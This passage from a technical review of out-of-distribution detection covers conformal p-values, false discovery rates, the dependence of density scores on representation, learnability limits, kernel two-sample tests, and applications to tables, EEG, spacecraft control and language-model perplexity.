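| Localization | Identifies individual inputs; reconstruction error can also point to pixels or sensors | Can point to high-scoring inputs, or to groups of variables with HLD | Separate KS tests point to features, and a domain classifier to the most distinctive inputs |

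## What can be guaranteed about any of these methods?

A user can control the false positive rate of any detector, even a bad one, because this requires only in-distribution data, which the user has plenty of. A guarantee that a detector will catch every shift is impossible, since it would also have to cover OOD data that nobody has seen.

### Conformal p-values

Suppose a detector has scored n calibration inputs, with higher scores meaning more anomalous. The *conformal p-value* of a new input with score s is

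p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

If the new input is in-distribution, its score and the n calibration scores are n + 1 draws from the same distribution. Without ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among them. If it is the k-th highest, then k − 1 calibration scores are above it and p = k/(n + 1). The p-value therefore takes each of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1 with the same probability, so the chance that p ≤ α is at most α. Ties can only make the p-value larger, so this bound still holds when they occur.

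If two of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. The permutation test for MMD uses the same formula for the same reason.

The guarantee on the false positive rate doesn't depend on how the detector computes its scores, so it holds for likelihoods, reconstruction errors and even random numbers. A detector that uses likelihoods from a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 can have a guaranteed false positive rate of 5 percent and still accept nearly every house number image in SVHN as in-distribution.

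The argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the joint distribution of the n + 1 inputs stays the same when their order changes. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a thousand calibration scans from only 20 patients are not exchangeable with the next scan if it comes from someone else, because scans of the same patient resemble each other. The calibration data must also be held out from training.

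The limit α also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A hospital that collects one set and uses it for years gets that set's false positive rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that for scores without ties, this rate follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. At α = 5 percent, 95 percent of calibration sets with 99 inputs give a rate between about 1.7 and 10 percent. With 999 inputs, the range is about 3.7 to 6.4 percent.

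They also adjust the p-values so that the limit holds at all thresholds for, say, 90 percent of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, to 0.0046. The detector then flags fewer inputs, including fewer OOD ones.

### When anomalies are rare

When OOD inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even at a low false positive rate. If 0.1 percent of inputs are OOD, a detector that catches 90 percent of them at a false positive rate of 1 percent flags 90 OOD inputs and 999 ordinary ones out of 100,000. About 8 percent of its alarms (90 of 1,089) are then correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09 percent while the detector still caught 90 percent of OOD inputs.

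Someone who has to review every alarm may prefer to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. To limit it to a target q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values.

The usual proof assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values share a calibration set. If the scores in that set happen to be low, every new input gets a lower p-value. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below q, again on average over calibration sets, because the shared set can only move the p-values in the same direction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the same result. The methods in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal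 Anomaly Detectors* (2024) reuse training data for calibration, which saves data but gives up the strict guarantee for finite samples. In the paper's experiments, the false discovery rate still never exceeded its target.

The procedure can also satisfy the guarantee by flagging nothing. With the 100,000 inputs above, 100 of them OOD, and q = 10 percent, it needs 100 p-values of at most 100 × 0.1/100,000 = 0.0001 to flag 100 inputs. A p-value that low requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs. With 999 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure flags nothing unless at least 1,000 inputs have that p-value. Normally, only about 100 in-distribution inputs and at most 100 OOD inputs would have it.

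Sharing calibration data causes more serious errors when a user combines the p-values into a test of the whole batch. Fisher's method adds up −2 log p over the m inputs and compares the sum with a chi-square distribution, which is correct only for independent p-values, and the shared data make them dependent. Bates and colleagues calculate that for large samples, with a batch three times the size of the calibration set, a test at the 5 percent level raises a false alarm 20.5 percent of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7 percent. They derive a threshold that corrects the error. A permutation test that shuffles the scores between the calibration set and the batch also avoids it, because it treats both as random samples.

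### Can the true density define an anomaly?

Controlling false alarms doesn't determine which inputs the detector should flag. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect density model can't determine this, because density depends on how the data is represented.

Suppose a factory makes square plates whose side length x is uniform between 0 and 1. The density of x is 1 everywhere, so no plate looks more anomalous than any other. Now describe each plate by its area, y = x². The change-of-variables formula divides the density by the derivative 2x:

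p(y) = 1/(2x) = 1/(2√y)

A plate with side 0.1 has a probability density of 5, and one with side 0.9 has a density of 0.56. A detector that flags the 5 percent of plates with the lowest density would flag those with sides above 0.95. If the factory instead recorded z = (1 − x)², the same rule would flag plates with sides below 0.05. Both descriptions contain the same information about each plate, and both densities are correct.

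The construction works for almost any data. Le Lan and Dinh start from a positive density p on a convex region and any continuous score s that stays above some positive number. They replace the last coordinate with the integral of p/s along its axis and leave the others unchanged. In the new coordinates, each point's density equals its score s. A suitable change of coordinates can therefore produce any ranking of the inputs. Another change makes the density constant, so a typicality test accepts every input.

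Fixing the distribution in advance doesn't help either. In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the densities of an ordinary input and an outlier while the data as a whole keep the same distribution, for example a standard normal. So knowing that a flow turns its training data into perfect noise isn't enough to determine where it sends a particular outlier. This also matters for tests on the noise vector, such as Signal in the Noise.

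Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's output should not depend on invertible changes to how the data is represented. Classifiers meet this requirement. A classifier that can recognise a horse from the pixels can in principle recognise the same horse from a losslessly compressed file.

One can reply that people choose representations deliberately. Pixel values suit human vision, and engineers measure quantities they expect to matter. The choice carries an assumption about anomalies, which a density ratio makes explicit. If b is the density of the expected anomalies, changing coordinates divides p and b by the same derivative, so the ratio p/b is unchanged. Flagging plates with a low density in y is equivalent to flagging plates with a low p/b when b is uniform in y. In terms of side length x, that b is 2x, so using this detector amounts to assuming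 that large plates are more common among the anomalies.

Le Lan and Dinh recommend such ratios and cite background models and compressors as examples, so their argument doesn't rule out density-based detection. They show that detection depends on both the density of the training data and a second quantity, which the user has to supply, knowingly or not.

### No detector beats chance against every alternative

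Zhang and colleagues attribute the high likelihoods of OOD images to estimation error, but they also prove that detectors can fail without it. Unless a score φ(x) determines the input almost completely, there are other distributions on which the detector does no better than guessing, even if the score is computed with full knowledge of the in-distribution density. For these distributions, the detector's power equals its false positive rate at every threshold.

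The proof changes which inputs produce each score while keeping the distribution of scores the same. Suppose 1,000 images all have the same probability under p. If a new source produces only one of these images, but with the total probability of all 1,000, the distribution of likelihoods under p stays the same. The same idea works for any other score, because the differences between two distributions of images can't all be represented by a single number.

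Scores therefore trade power against some distributions for power against others. A likelihood ratio is the best possible test if its second density describes the actual OOD data, but another ratio will be better for other data. A detector can still work on house numbers, but a claim to detect OOD data in general has no definite meaning unless it specifies which OOD distributions count.

### What can a detector learn from in-distribution data alone?

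In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked what such a specification must contain. In their setting, an algorithm receives only in-distribution examples and chooses a rule from a given class. They call OOD detection learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best rule in the class as the number of examples grows, for every permitted pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions.

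If all pairs of in-distribution and OOD distributions are permitted, no algorithm trained only on in-distribution data can be guaranteed to get close to the best rule in any non-trivial class. For example, suppose the in-distribution data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and half of the inputs in use are OOD. If the OOD data have mean 2 and the same variance, the best rule flags x above 1. If they have mean −2, it flags x below −1. The training data are identical in both cases, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between the two rules. The wrong rule flags 16 percent of in-distribution inputs and only 0.1 percent of OOD inputs.

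Detection can be unlearnable even when the two distributions never produce the same input. Fang and colleagues prove this for any class of rules that has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), can flag any given input and contains rules that accept infinitely many inputs. For fully connected neural networks, detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^3072, or about 10^7398, possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a realistic training set.

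The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so they don't come only from the difficulty of choosing a threshold. It also identifies learnable cases, such as images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training data. It concludes that different situations need different algorithms.

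Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, separate two standards. *Uniform* learnability requires one number of examples that is enough for every permitted pair of distributions. *Non-uniform* learnability lets the required number depend on the pair. The table gives their results when the two distributions share no inputs:

| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
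|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between in-distribution and OOD inputs | Yes | If the in-distribution region also has a known maximum size |
| A known limit on how abruptly one of the two densities changes | Yes | If the in-distribution region also has a known maximum size |
| A convex in-distribution region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
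| A convex in-distribution region and an in-distribution density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

The negative answer in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that rules of finite VC dimension would be enough. The counterexample uses rules that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. If all OOD inputs equal a single unknown number, and the in-distribution data are uniform over the rest of the interval, no finite training set is enough to identify that number. If the number is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, a detector that flags 5 percent of the interval has a 5 percent chance of catching it.

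If the minimum distance τ between in-distribution and OOD inputs is known, a simple algorithm can accept every input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false positive rate falls towards zero as the training examples fill the in-distribution region. If the in-distribution density can't change abruptly, an algorithm can instead estimate that density and accept inputs where it is high enough. This gives density-based detection a guarantee, but the user has to know in advance that the assumptions hold. Filling a region can also take an enormous number of examples in high dimensions.

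### Why MMD can detect any fixed difference

The guarantees for batches look much better. In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) show that with some kernels, the true MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are equal. These kernels are called *characteristic*, and they include the Gaussian and Laplace kernels. A quadratic polynomial kernel is not characteristic. It compares only means, variances and covariances, so it can't distinguish a normal distribution from a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance.

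With a characteristic kernel, the true MMD between two different distributions is a fixed positive number. As both samples grow, the estimate approaches that number while the test's threshold falls towards zero, so the power approaches one. A test with this property is called *consistent*. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) notes that the ordinary MMD test needs a characteristic kernel to be consistent, and *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* proves consistency for its faster statistic.

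A permutation test also controls the false-alarm rate at every sample size, as Hagrass and Sriperumbudur (2026) explain in *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing*. The smallest MMD the test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(m + n) when both samples grow together, and no other test improves on that rate.

Changing coordinates undermines a density threshold but not this guarantee. If two batches of plates have different distributions of side length, they also have different distributions of area. Measuring area instead of side length may raise or lower the test's power at a given sample size, but with a characteristic kernel the power still approaches one as the sample size grows.

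This does not contradict the results on single inputs, because a batch can reveal a change that no single input does, as in the earlier example of 100 horse photographs. The proposition by Zhang and colleagues concerns power against every alternative when the detector has only one input, whereas consistency concerns power against a fixed alternative as the number of inputs grows without limit.

For the same reason, consistency guarantees nothing about a test's power at a fixed sample size, as Gretton and colleagues point out. Suppose a shift replaces one input in a million. A batch of 1,000 then has a 99.9 percent chance of containing no replaced inputs, so a test with a false positive rate of 5 percent can have a power of at most 5.1 percent, whatever statistic it uses.

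The kernel can also make a large difference hard to detect. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur write the squared MMD as a weighted sum of squared differences between the distributions. The terms run roughly from broad features to fine detail, and their weights fall towards zero. If the distributions differ only in fine detail, the MMD is tiny and the test needs many more inputs. A remedy is to narrow the kernel as the sample grows, or to reweight the terms so that fine detail counts for more.

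If the user first compresses the images to softmax outputs or likelihoods, the guarantee covers only differences that survive the compression.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, apply the argument about density ratios to trained models. The user wants to know the probability that an input is OOD, which by Bayes' rule depends on p(x|OOD)/p(x). A generative model estimates only p(x), so a better estimate of p(x) need not give a better detector.

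In the simplest example, the in-distribution data have mean 0, the OOD data have mean 2, and both are normal with variance 1. The user fits a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The correct value, μ = 0, gives an AUROC of 0.855, because the detector flags points far from 0 on both sides. As μ goes to minus infinity, the model fits the in-distribution data increasingly badly, but the AUROC rises to 0.921 because the detector ranks larger values as more anomalous.

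They found the same conflict in a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to its features, the model underlying the Mahalanobis detector. They then degraded the mixture in steps by moving its covariance matrix towards the identity matrix, which ignores all correlations between features. At every step, the likelihood of in-distribution data fell while the AUROC for images of new classes rose.

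The problem persisted in larger generative models. Across RealNVP flows of various sizes trained on CelebA, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 eventually fell as the likelihood on faces improved. Li and colleagues scored images by the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent image generator, trained on ImageNet. This score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on photographs of textures. The model often reconstructed noisy textures accurately although it had never trained on them.

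Part of the difficulty is that a density model also learns distinctions the user doesn't care about. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the training data, but the cats belong to 10 breeds and the dogs to 1,000. A model that learns how common each breed is will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat. Someone who wants to detect other animals needs a model of the two species instead. Typicality similarly depends on which statistic the user chooses to measure. For a standard normal distribution in many dimensions, the origin is very atypical by its length but typical by the average of its coordinates.

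The one-dimensional example also answers part of the criticism. The wrong model does better only because the OOD data happen to lie on the right. If their mean were −2, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the correct model's would still be 0.855. The improvement in the Gaussian mixture may likewise depend on the OOD images that Li and colleagues chose. Also, a single Gaussian per class is unlikely to be close to the true distribution of features even before it is degraded.

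A stronger reply relies on the assumption of separate supports, which Zhang and colleagues defend. If it holds, a perfect model gives every OOD input a density of zero, so detection requires no other information about p(x|OOD). The assumption also answers the plates example, because a change of coordinates that is smooth in both directions can't turn a density of zero into a positive one. On this view, better density models are worth pursuing.

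Le Lan and Dinh object that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes every image possible under both distributions, but so small an overlap need not cause errors in practice. A more serious limitation is that the reply covers only new kinds of input. A change in the proportion of horses, or a slightly noisier camera, produces inputs that could also have come from the training distribution, so their true density is not zero.

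The classifier's features may not satisfy the assumption either. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ImageNet and OOD features, and it could not completely separate the two. Even for the largest network they tested, the AUROC stayed below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features, although a nonlinear classifier might lower it.

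## Do the findings hold outside small images?

The best-known failures of likelihood and reconstruction error occur on images of 32 × 32 pixels, which have thousands of strongly correlated values. Tables, brain recordings, control systems and text each differ from such images in their own way, so results from them help show which failures are general and which are specific to images.

### Tabular data

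Kirichenko and colleagues saw no reversal of likelihoods on two tabular datasets. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, extended the test to all 47 tables in the ADBench collection. Most of these tables have fewer than 100 features. For each table, they trained a simple normalizing flow on half of the normal data and used its likelihood to separate the other half from the anomalies. They then compared the flow's performance with that of 13 other detectors.

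The flow had the highest mean AUROC, 0.858. The best competitor reached 0.836 and PCA 0.772. DAGMM, the autoencoder with a Gaussian mixture on its codes, reached 0.647 and had the worst average rank. Kim and colleagues chose one configuration per detector by its average AUROC on these same tables, so all the figures are somewhat too high.

The flow's AUROC was below 0.5 on only one table, yeast, where it was 0.465. Eight of the 13 competitors also scored below 0.5 there. Kim and colleagues argue that a low AUROC isn't surprising if a dataset is hard for every detector, so they propose a relative definition. A likelihood failure counts as counterintuitive if more than a fraction β of the competitors have a higher AUROC and the smallest of their leads exceeds γ. They varied β from 8/13 to 12/13 and γ from 0.3 to 0.6, and no table met both conditions at any setting.

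This definition is lenient towards the flow. If the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.06, twelve competitors had 0.95 and the thirteenth had 0.07, the smallest lead over the likelihood would be 0.01 and the case would not count. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because no competitor led the flow by more than 0.166 on any table. The plain likelihood also did better overall than the typicality test, so a correction designed for images made detection worse here.

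Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from images partly to dimension. The entropy identity implies that OOD data that vary less than the training data can have higher likelihoods even under a perfect model. Kim and colleagues prove that for independent features that vary less in the OOD data, a lower bound on the gap in average log-likelihood falls linearly with the number of features. Suppose every feature is normal with mean 0 and has variance 1 in the training data and 0.8 in the OOD data. The likelihood then has an AUROC of 0.37 with 10 features, 0.13 with 100 and less than 0.001 with 1,000.

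They tested this by reducing images to a smaller number of nearly independent components. For a flow trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it rose only from 0.231 to 0.314. Thirty features is an ordinary size for a table, yet the flow still usually assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to photographs. The number of dimensions therefore affects how severe a reversal is, but it can't fully explain why tables rarely show one. The type of anomaly may matter too, because fraudulent payments or failing machines may often be more scattered than normal data, which would tend to lower their likelihoods in any number of dimensions.

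The other part of the explanation is that features in a table are less strongly correlated than pixels. To measure this, Kim and colleagues divided each dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of features. The ratio was below 0.02 for four image datasets and between 0.39 and 0.81 for four tables listed for comparison. Of the 28 tables on which the flow ranked third or lower, 21 had a ratio below 0.4. This count supports the explanation only if such low ratios are less common among the other 19 tables.

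A batch test based on average likelihood can be weak even without a reversal, as in the tabular experiments with probabilistic circuits.

### Brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) used two hospital datasets, TUAB with more than 2,300 participants and CAUEEG with 1,122. They cut the recordings into two-second segments with 19 channels, each measured 100 times per second. Each segment therefore has 3,800 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 image.

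On each dataset, they trained a continuous flow without labels and a classifier with diagnostic labels. They created OOD data by altering the test segments in ways that could happen by accident in a clinic, such as connecting electrodes in the wrong order. The table gives the AUROC for some of these changes on TUAB, including results for density of states estimation (DoSE) and Signal in the Noise (SITN):

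| Change | Classifier confidence | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.383 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Different reference electrode | 0.517 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Filter against activity below 8 Hz | 0.446 | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
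| Filter against activity above 45 Hz | 0.499 | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.822 |
| Filter against activity above 15 Hz | 0.511 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

Almost the same reversal occurs in EEG. Filtering out fast activity smooths the signal, and the flow assigned the smoothed segment a higher likelihood than the original in 98 percent of pairs. On CAUEEG, the AUROC for detecting the same filter was 0.007. Among the unaltered segments, those with completely flat channels had the highest likelihoods, just as single-colour images do. More training data made the likelihood worse at detecting the wrong sampling rate.

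The corrections also behave much as they do on images. Typicality detected strong smoothing, but it did no better than guessing for the mildest filter and worse than the plain likelihood for shuffled channels. SITN was best in all 15 conditions on TUAB, but DoSE beat it in six of 15 on CAUEEG. Bomatter and Gouk helped develop SITN, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

They also measured whether detection prevents wrong diagnoses. The classifier, which separates normal from abnormal recordings, was right on 80.5 percent of the unaltered TUAB segments. When they added an equal number of segments with the wrong sampling rate, accuracy fell to 67.5 percent, which implies about 55 percent on the altered ones. Rejecting segments with SITN restored accuracy to 80.7 percent but left half of the segments without a prediction. Rejecting segments on which the classifier had low confidence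 raised accuracy only to 69.3 percent.

On unaltered segments alone, however, rejecting low-confidence cases raised accuracy to 83.8 percent, while SITN hardly changed it. Classifier confidence helps find ambiguous cases among familiar recordings, and SITN helps find unfamiliar ones. Using both gave 84.1 percent accuracy on the mixed data.

### Control and robotics

*OOD-RL-Bench*, from July 2026, tests eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulation in which a trained program has to land a spacecraft. Eight numbers describe the craft's state, including its position, speed and tilt. The detectors learn from 30 normal flights and then score flights of up to 500 steps in which a fault begins at step 166. The test covers nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and delayed readings, with 20 flights for each.

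The table gives averages over the nine faults for five of the detectors. The false positive rate is the rate at a threshold that catches 95 percent of the faulty steps. The delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm at the detector's own threshold. A flight without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

| Detector | AUROC | False positive rate | Delay in steps |
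|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 |
| Statistics of a recent time window | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 |

The dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action, and its score is the prediction error. It had the best AUROC but raised alarms late, because its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data.

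The autoencoder was not the best detector for any fault. Its false positive rate ranged from 0.033 for the fault it detected best to 0.949, no better than guessing, for the one it detected worst. The kernel density estimate was best when a fault moved the craft into unfamiliar states, with an AUROC of 0.997 for a sudden change in the distribution of readings and 0.919 for the stuck control.

Delayed readings were much harder to detect, and even the dynamics model reached only 0.697. Each delayed reading is an ordinary state that arrives late, so a density model of single states can't detect it, however accurate its densities are. The experiment used only eight numbers per state and one simulated task, so it can't show whether the reversals seen in images also occur with camera input.

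### When successive inputs are not independent

The states of a spacecraft change systematically during a flight, and a detector can mistake this for a fault. *OOD-RL-Bench* compares detectors' scores before and after step 166 in flights without any fault. A detector that measures how fast similar trajectories diverge had an AUROC of 0.812, where chance is 0.5. Five others were above 0.6, and the autoencoder was at 0.457.

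The AUROCs in the table avoid this problem by comparing each score from a faulty flight with the score at the same step of a fault-free flight that used the same random seed. This matching lowered the trajectory detector's average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539. In real use there is no matching fault-free flight, but a user could set a separate threshold for each phase of a flight.

Neighbouring steps also resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent inputs. Suppose the correlation between successive scores is 0.9 and falls by the same factor with each further step. The average of n scores is then about as precise as the average of n × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9) independent scores, so 334 steps give about the same precision as 18 independent ones. A two-sided test on the average that treats the steps as independent and has a nominal false positive rate of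 5 percent would raise a false alarm about 65 percent of the time.

A permutation test that shuffles single steps has the same problem, since the shuffled samples no longer have runs of similar values. Shuffling whole flights is valid if the flights are independent, but the sample is then much smaller. Thirty reference flights and 20 new ones may contain up to 25,000 steps, but they are only 50 independent units.

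EEG recordings raise the same difficulty. If the likelihood scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC of 0.461 for the 45 Hz filter corresponds to a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations in the mean score. A two-sided test on the mean would have 90 percent power to detect that shift with about 550 independent segments, or 18 minutes of recording. But segments from one patient are not independent. If a patient's mean differs from the group's by more than 0.14 standard deviations, the test may detect that difference instead of the filter's effect.

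### Likelihood and perplexity for text

A language model is an autoregressive density model whose inputs are tokens (words or parts of words). The log-likelihood of a text is a sum over its tokens, so longer texts get lower values. If each token contributes −3 nats, a review of 20 tokens scores −60 and a post of 200 tokens scores −600, whatever they are about. *Perplexity* corrects for this by averaging over the T tokens:

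perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

A high perplexity marks a text as unusual. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) showed how text length affects the likelihood, using Llama 2, a language model from 2023. With long newsgroup posts as in-distribution data and short sentences from film reviews as OOD data, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008.

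Perplexity has its own weaknesses, which Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, studied with the small models of the time. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the in-distribution texts and used its perplexity as one score. The other score was the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier, measured by its highest class probability. They distinguished changes of style or source from new classes:

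| In-distribution data, OOD data | Kind of change | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), business reviews (Yelp) | Source | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Film reviews (IMDB), business reviews (Yelp) | Source | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Five news topics, 36 other news topics | New classes | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four encyclopedia categories, ten others | New classes | 0.754 | 0.888 |

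Perplexity was better on 11 of the 12 pairs that differed in style or source, and confidence was better on both pairs with new classes. Arora and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier's output depends mainly on features that predict the label, such as "best" in a review, whereas perplexity depends on every word, including "film" or "restaurant".

Because perplexity is sensitive to every word, it also flags harmless changes. The classifier trained on SST-2 was 0.6 percentage points more accurate on the Yelp reviews than on its own test data, yet perplexity separated the two datasets almost perfectly.

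Perplexity can also fail on text, because a language model can predict repeated words easily, as a flow can predict the next pixel of a plain background. When Arora and colleagues tested perplexity on sentence pairs with "and true is true" added five times, its AUROC was 0.196. On pairs whose sentences differed mainly by one word replaced with its opposite, it was 0.045. According to *Detecting the Machine* (2026), GPT-2 and GPT-Neo also assign lower perplexity to machine-written text than to human writing, so a detector of machine-written text has to reverse the score.

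Perplexity can still be related to the training data despite these failures. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that the perplexity of a statement under the language model OLMo correlates highly with how often the statement's word sequences occur in OLMo's training corpus.

### Likelihood ratios and embeddings for text

The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues needs a background model, and anyone who has fine-tuned a language model already has one. Zhang and colleagues score a text by

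S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Fine-tuning on legal documents, for example, should raise the likelihood of a new contract much more than that of a recipe, so the recipe gets the higher score. On the newsgroup posts and film reviews, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000.

Length may contribute to that perfect result, since the ratio is also summed over tokens. If fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of any text by 0.2 nats per token, a 200-token post has a log-ratio of −40 and a 20-token review has −4, so the review looks more anomalous whatever its content. But the ratio also reached 1.000 on IMDB film reviews, where the likelihood scored 0.755, which suggests that length has a much weaker effect there.

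The ratio depends on how well the base model describes the OOD data. Using the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.721 to 0.991 on spam in the Enron email collection, but lowered it from 0.960 to 0.866 on spam text messages. Zhang and colleagues point out that such messages often contain deliberate misspellings, which are also unlikely under the base model.

The ratio also performed poorly on short questions. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, computing the ratio on the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.130 on general yes-or-no questions. Computing it on the model's answer instead raised the AUROC to 0.614.

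A detector can also measure distances between embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent text. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) found that distances in a pretrained model's embeddings detected texts from other domains almost perfectly without fine-tuning. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) compared embeddings from several models, including Llama 3, and found that the quality of the embeddings strongly affected detection. They also found that deep detectors had no advantage over simple methods such as measuring the distance to the nearest training examples.

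*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings with perplexity on a model that summarises BBC news articles. Perplexity here is based on the probability the model assigns to its own summary. It had an average AUROC of 0.638 over four kinds of OOD text, and was worse than guessing on news from CNN and the Daily Mail, at 0.417. The Mahalanobis distance of the summary's average embedding had an AUROC of 0.860.

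On English-to-French translation, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.723 and 0.715. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference from the summarization results to the tasks. An article has more good summaries than a sentence has good translations, so a summary can have a high perplexity even when the article is familiar.

The paper's own method learns which tokens to weight more heavily, because averaging all token embeddings equally can hide a difference between texts. For example, if an ordinary text has token embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and an unusual one has (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both averages are zero. The method scored 0.964 on the summaries and 0.774 on the translations.

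These experiments use smaller or older models than the leading ones of 2026. When the same methods are applied to the leading models, it can be hard to define which data are in-distribution. Hofmann and colleagues note that the training data of large language models are often secret and very broad, and that training has several phases with different data. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents can define those documents as in-distribution. For a general-purpose assistant, it is unclear which texts should count, so there is no obvious calibration set for a detector or reference sample for a two-sample test.
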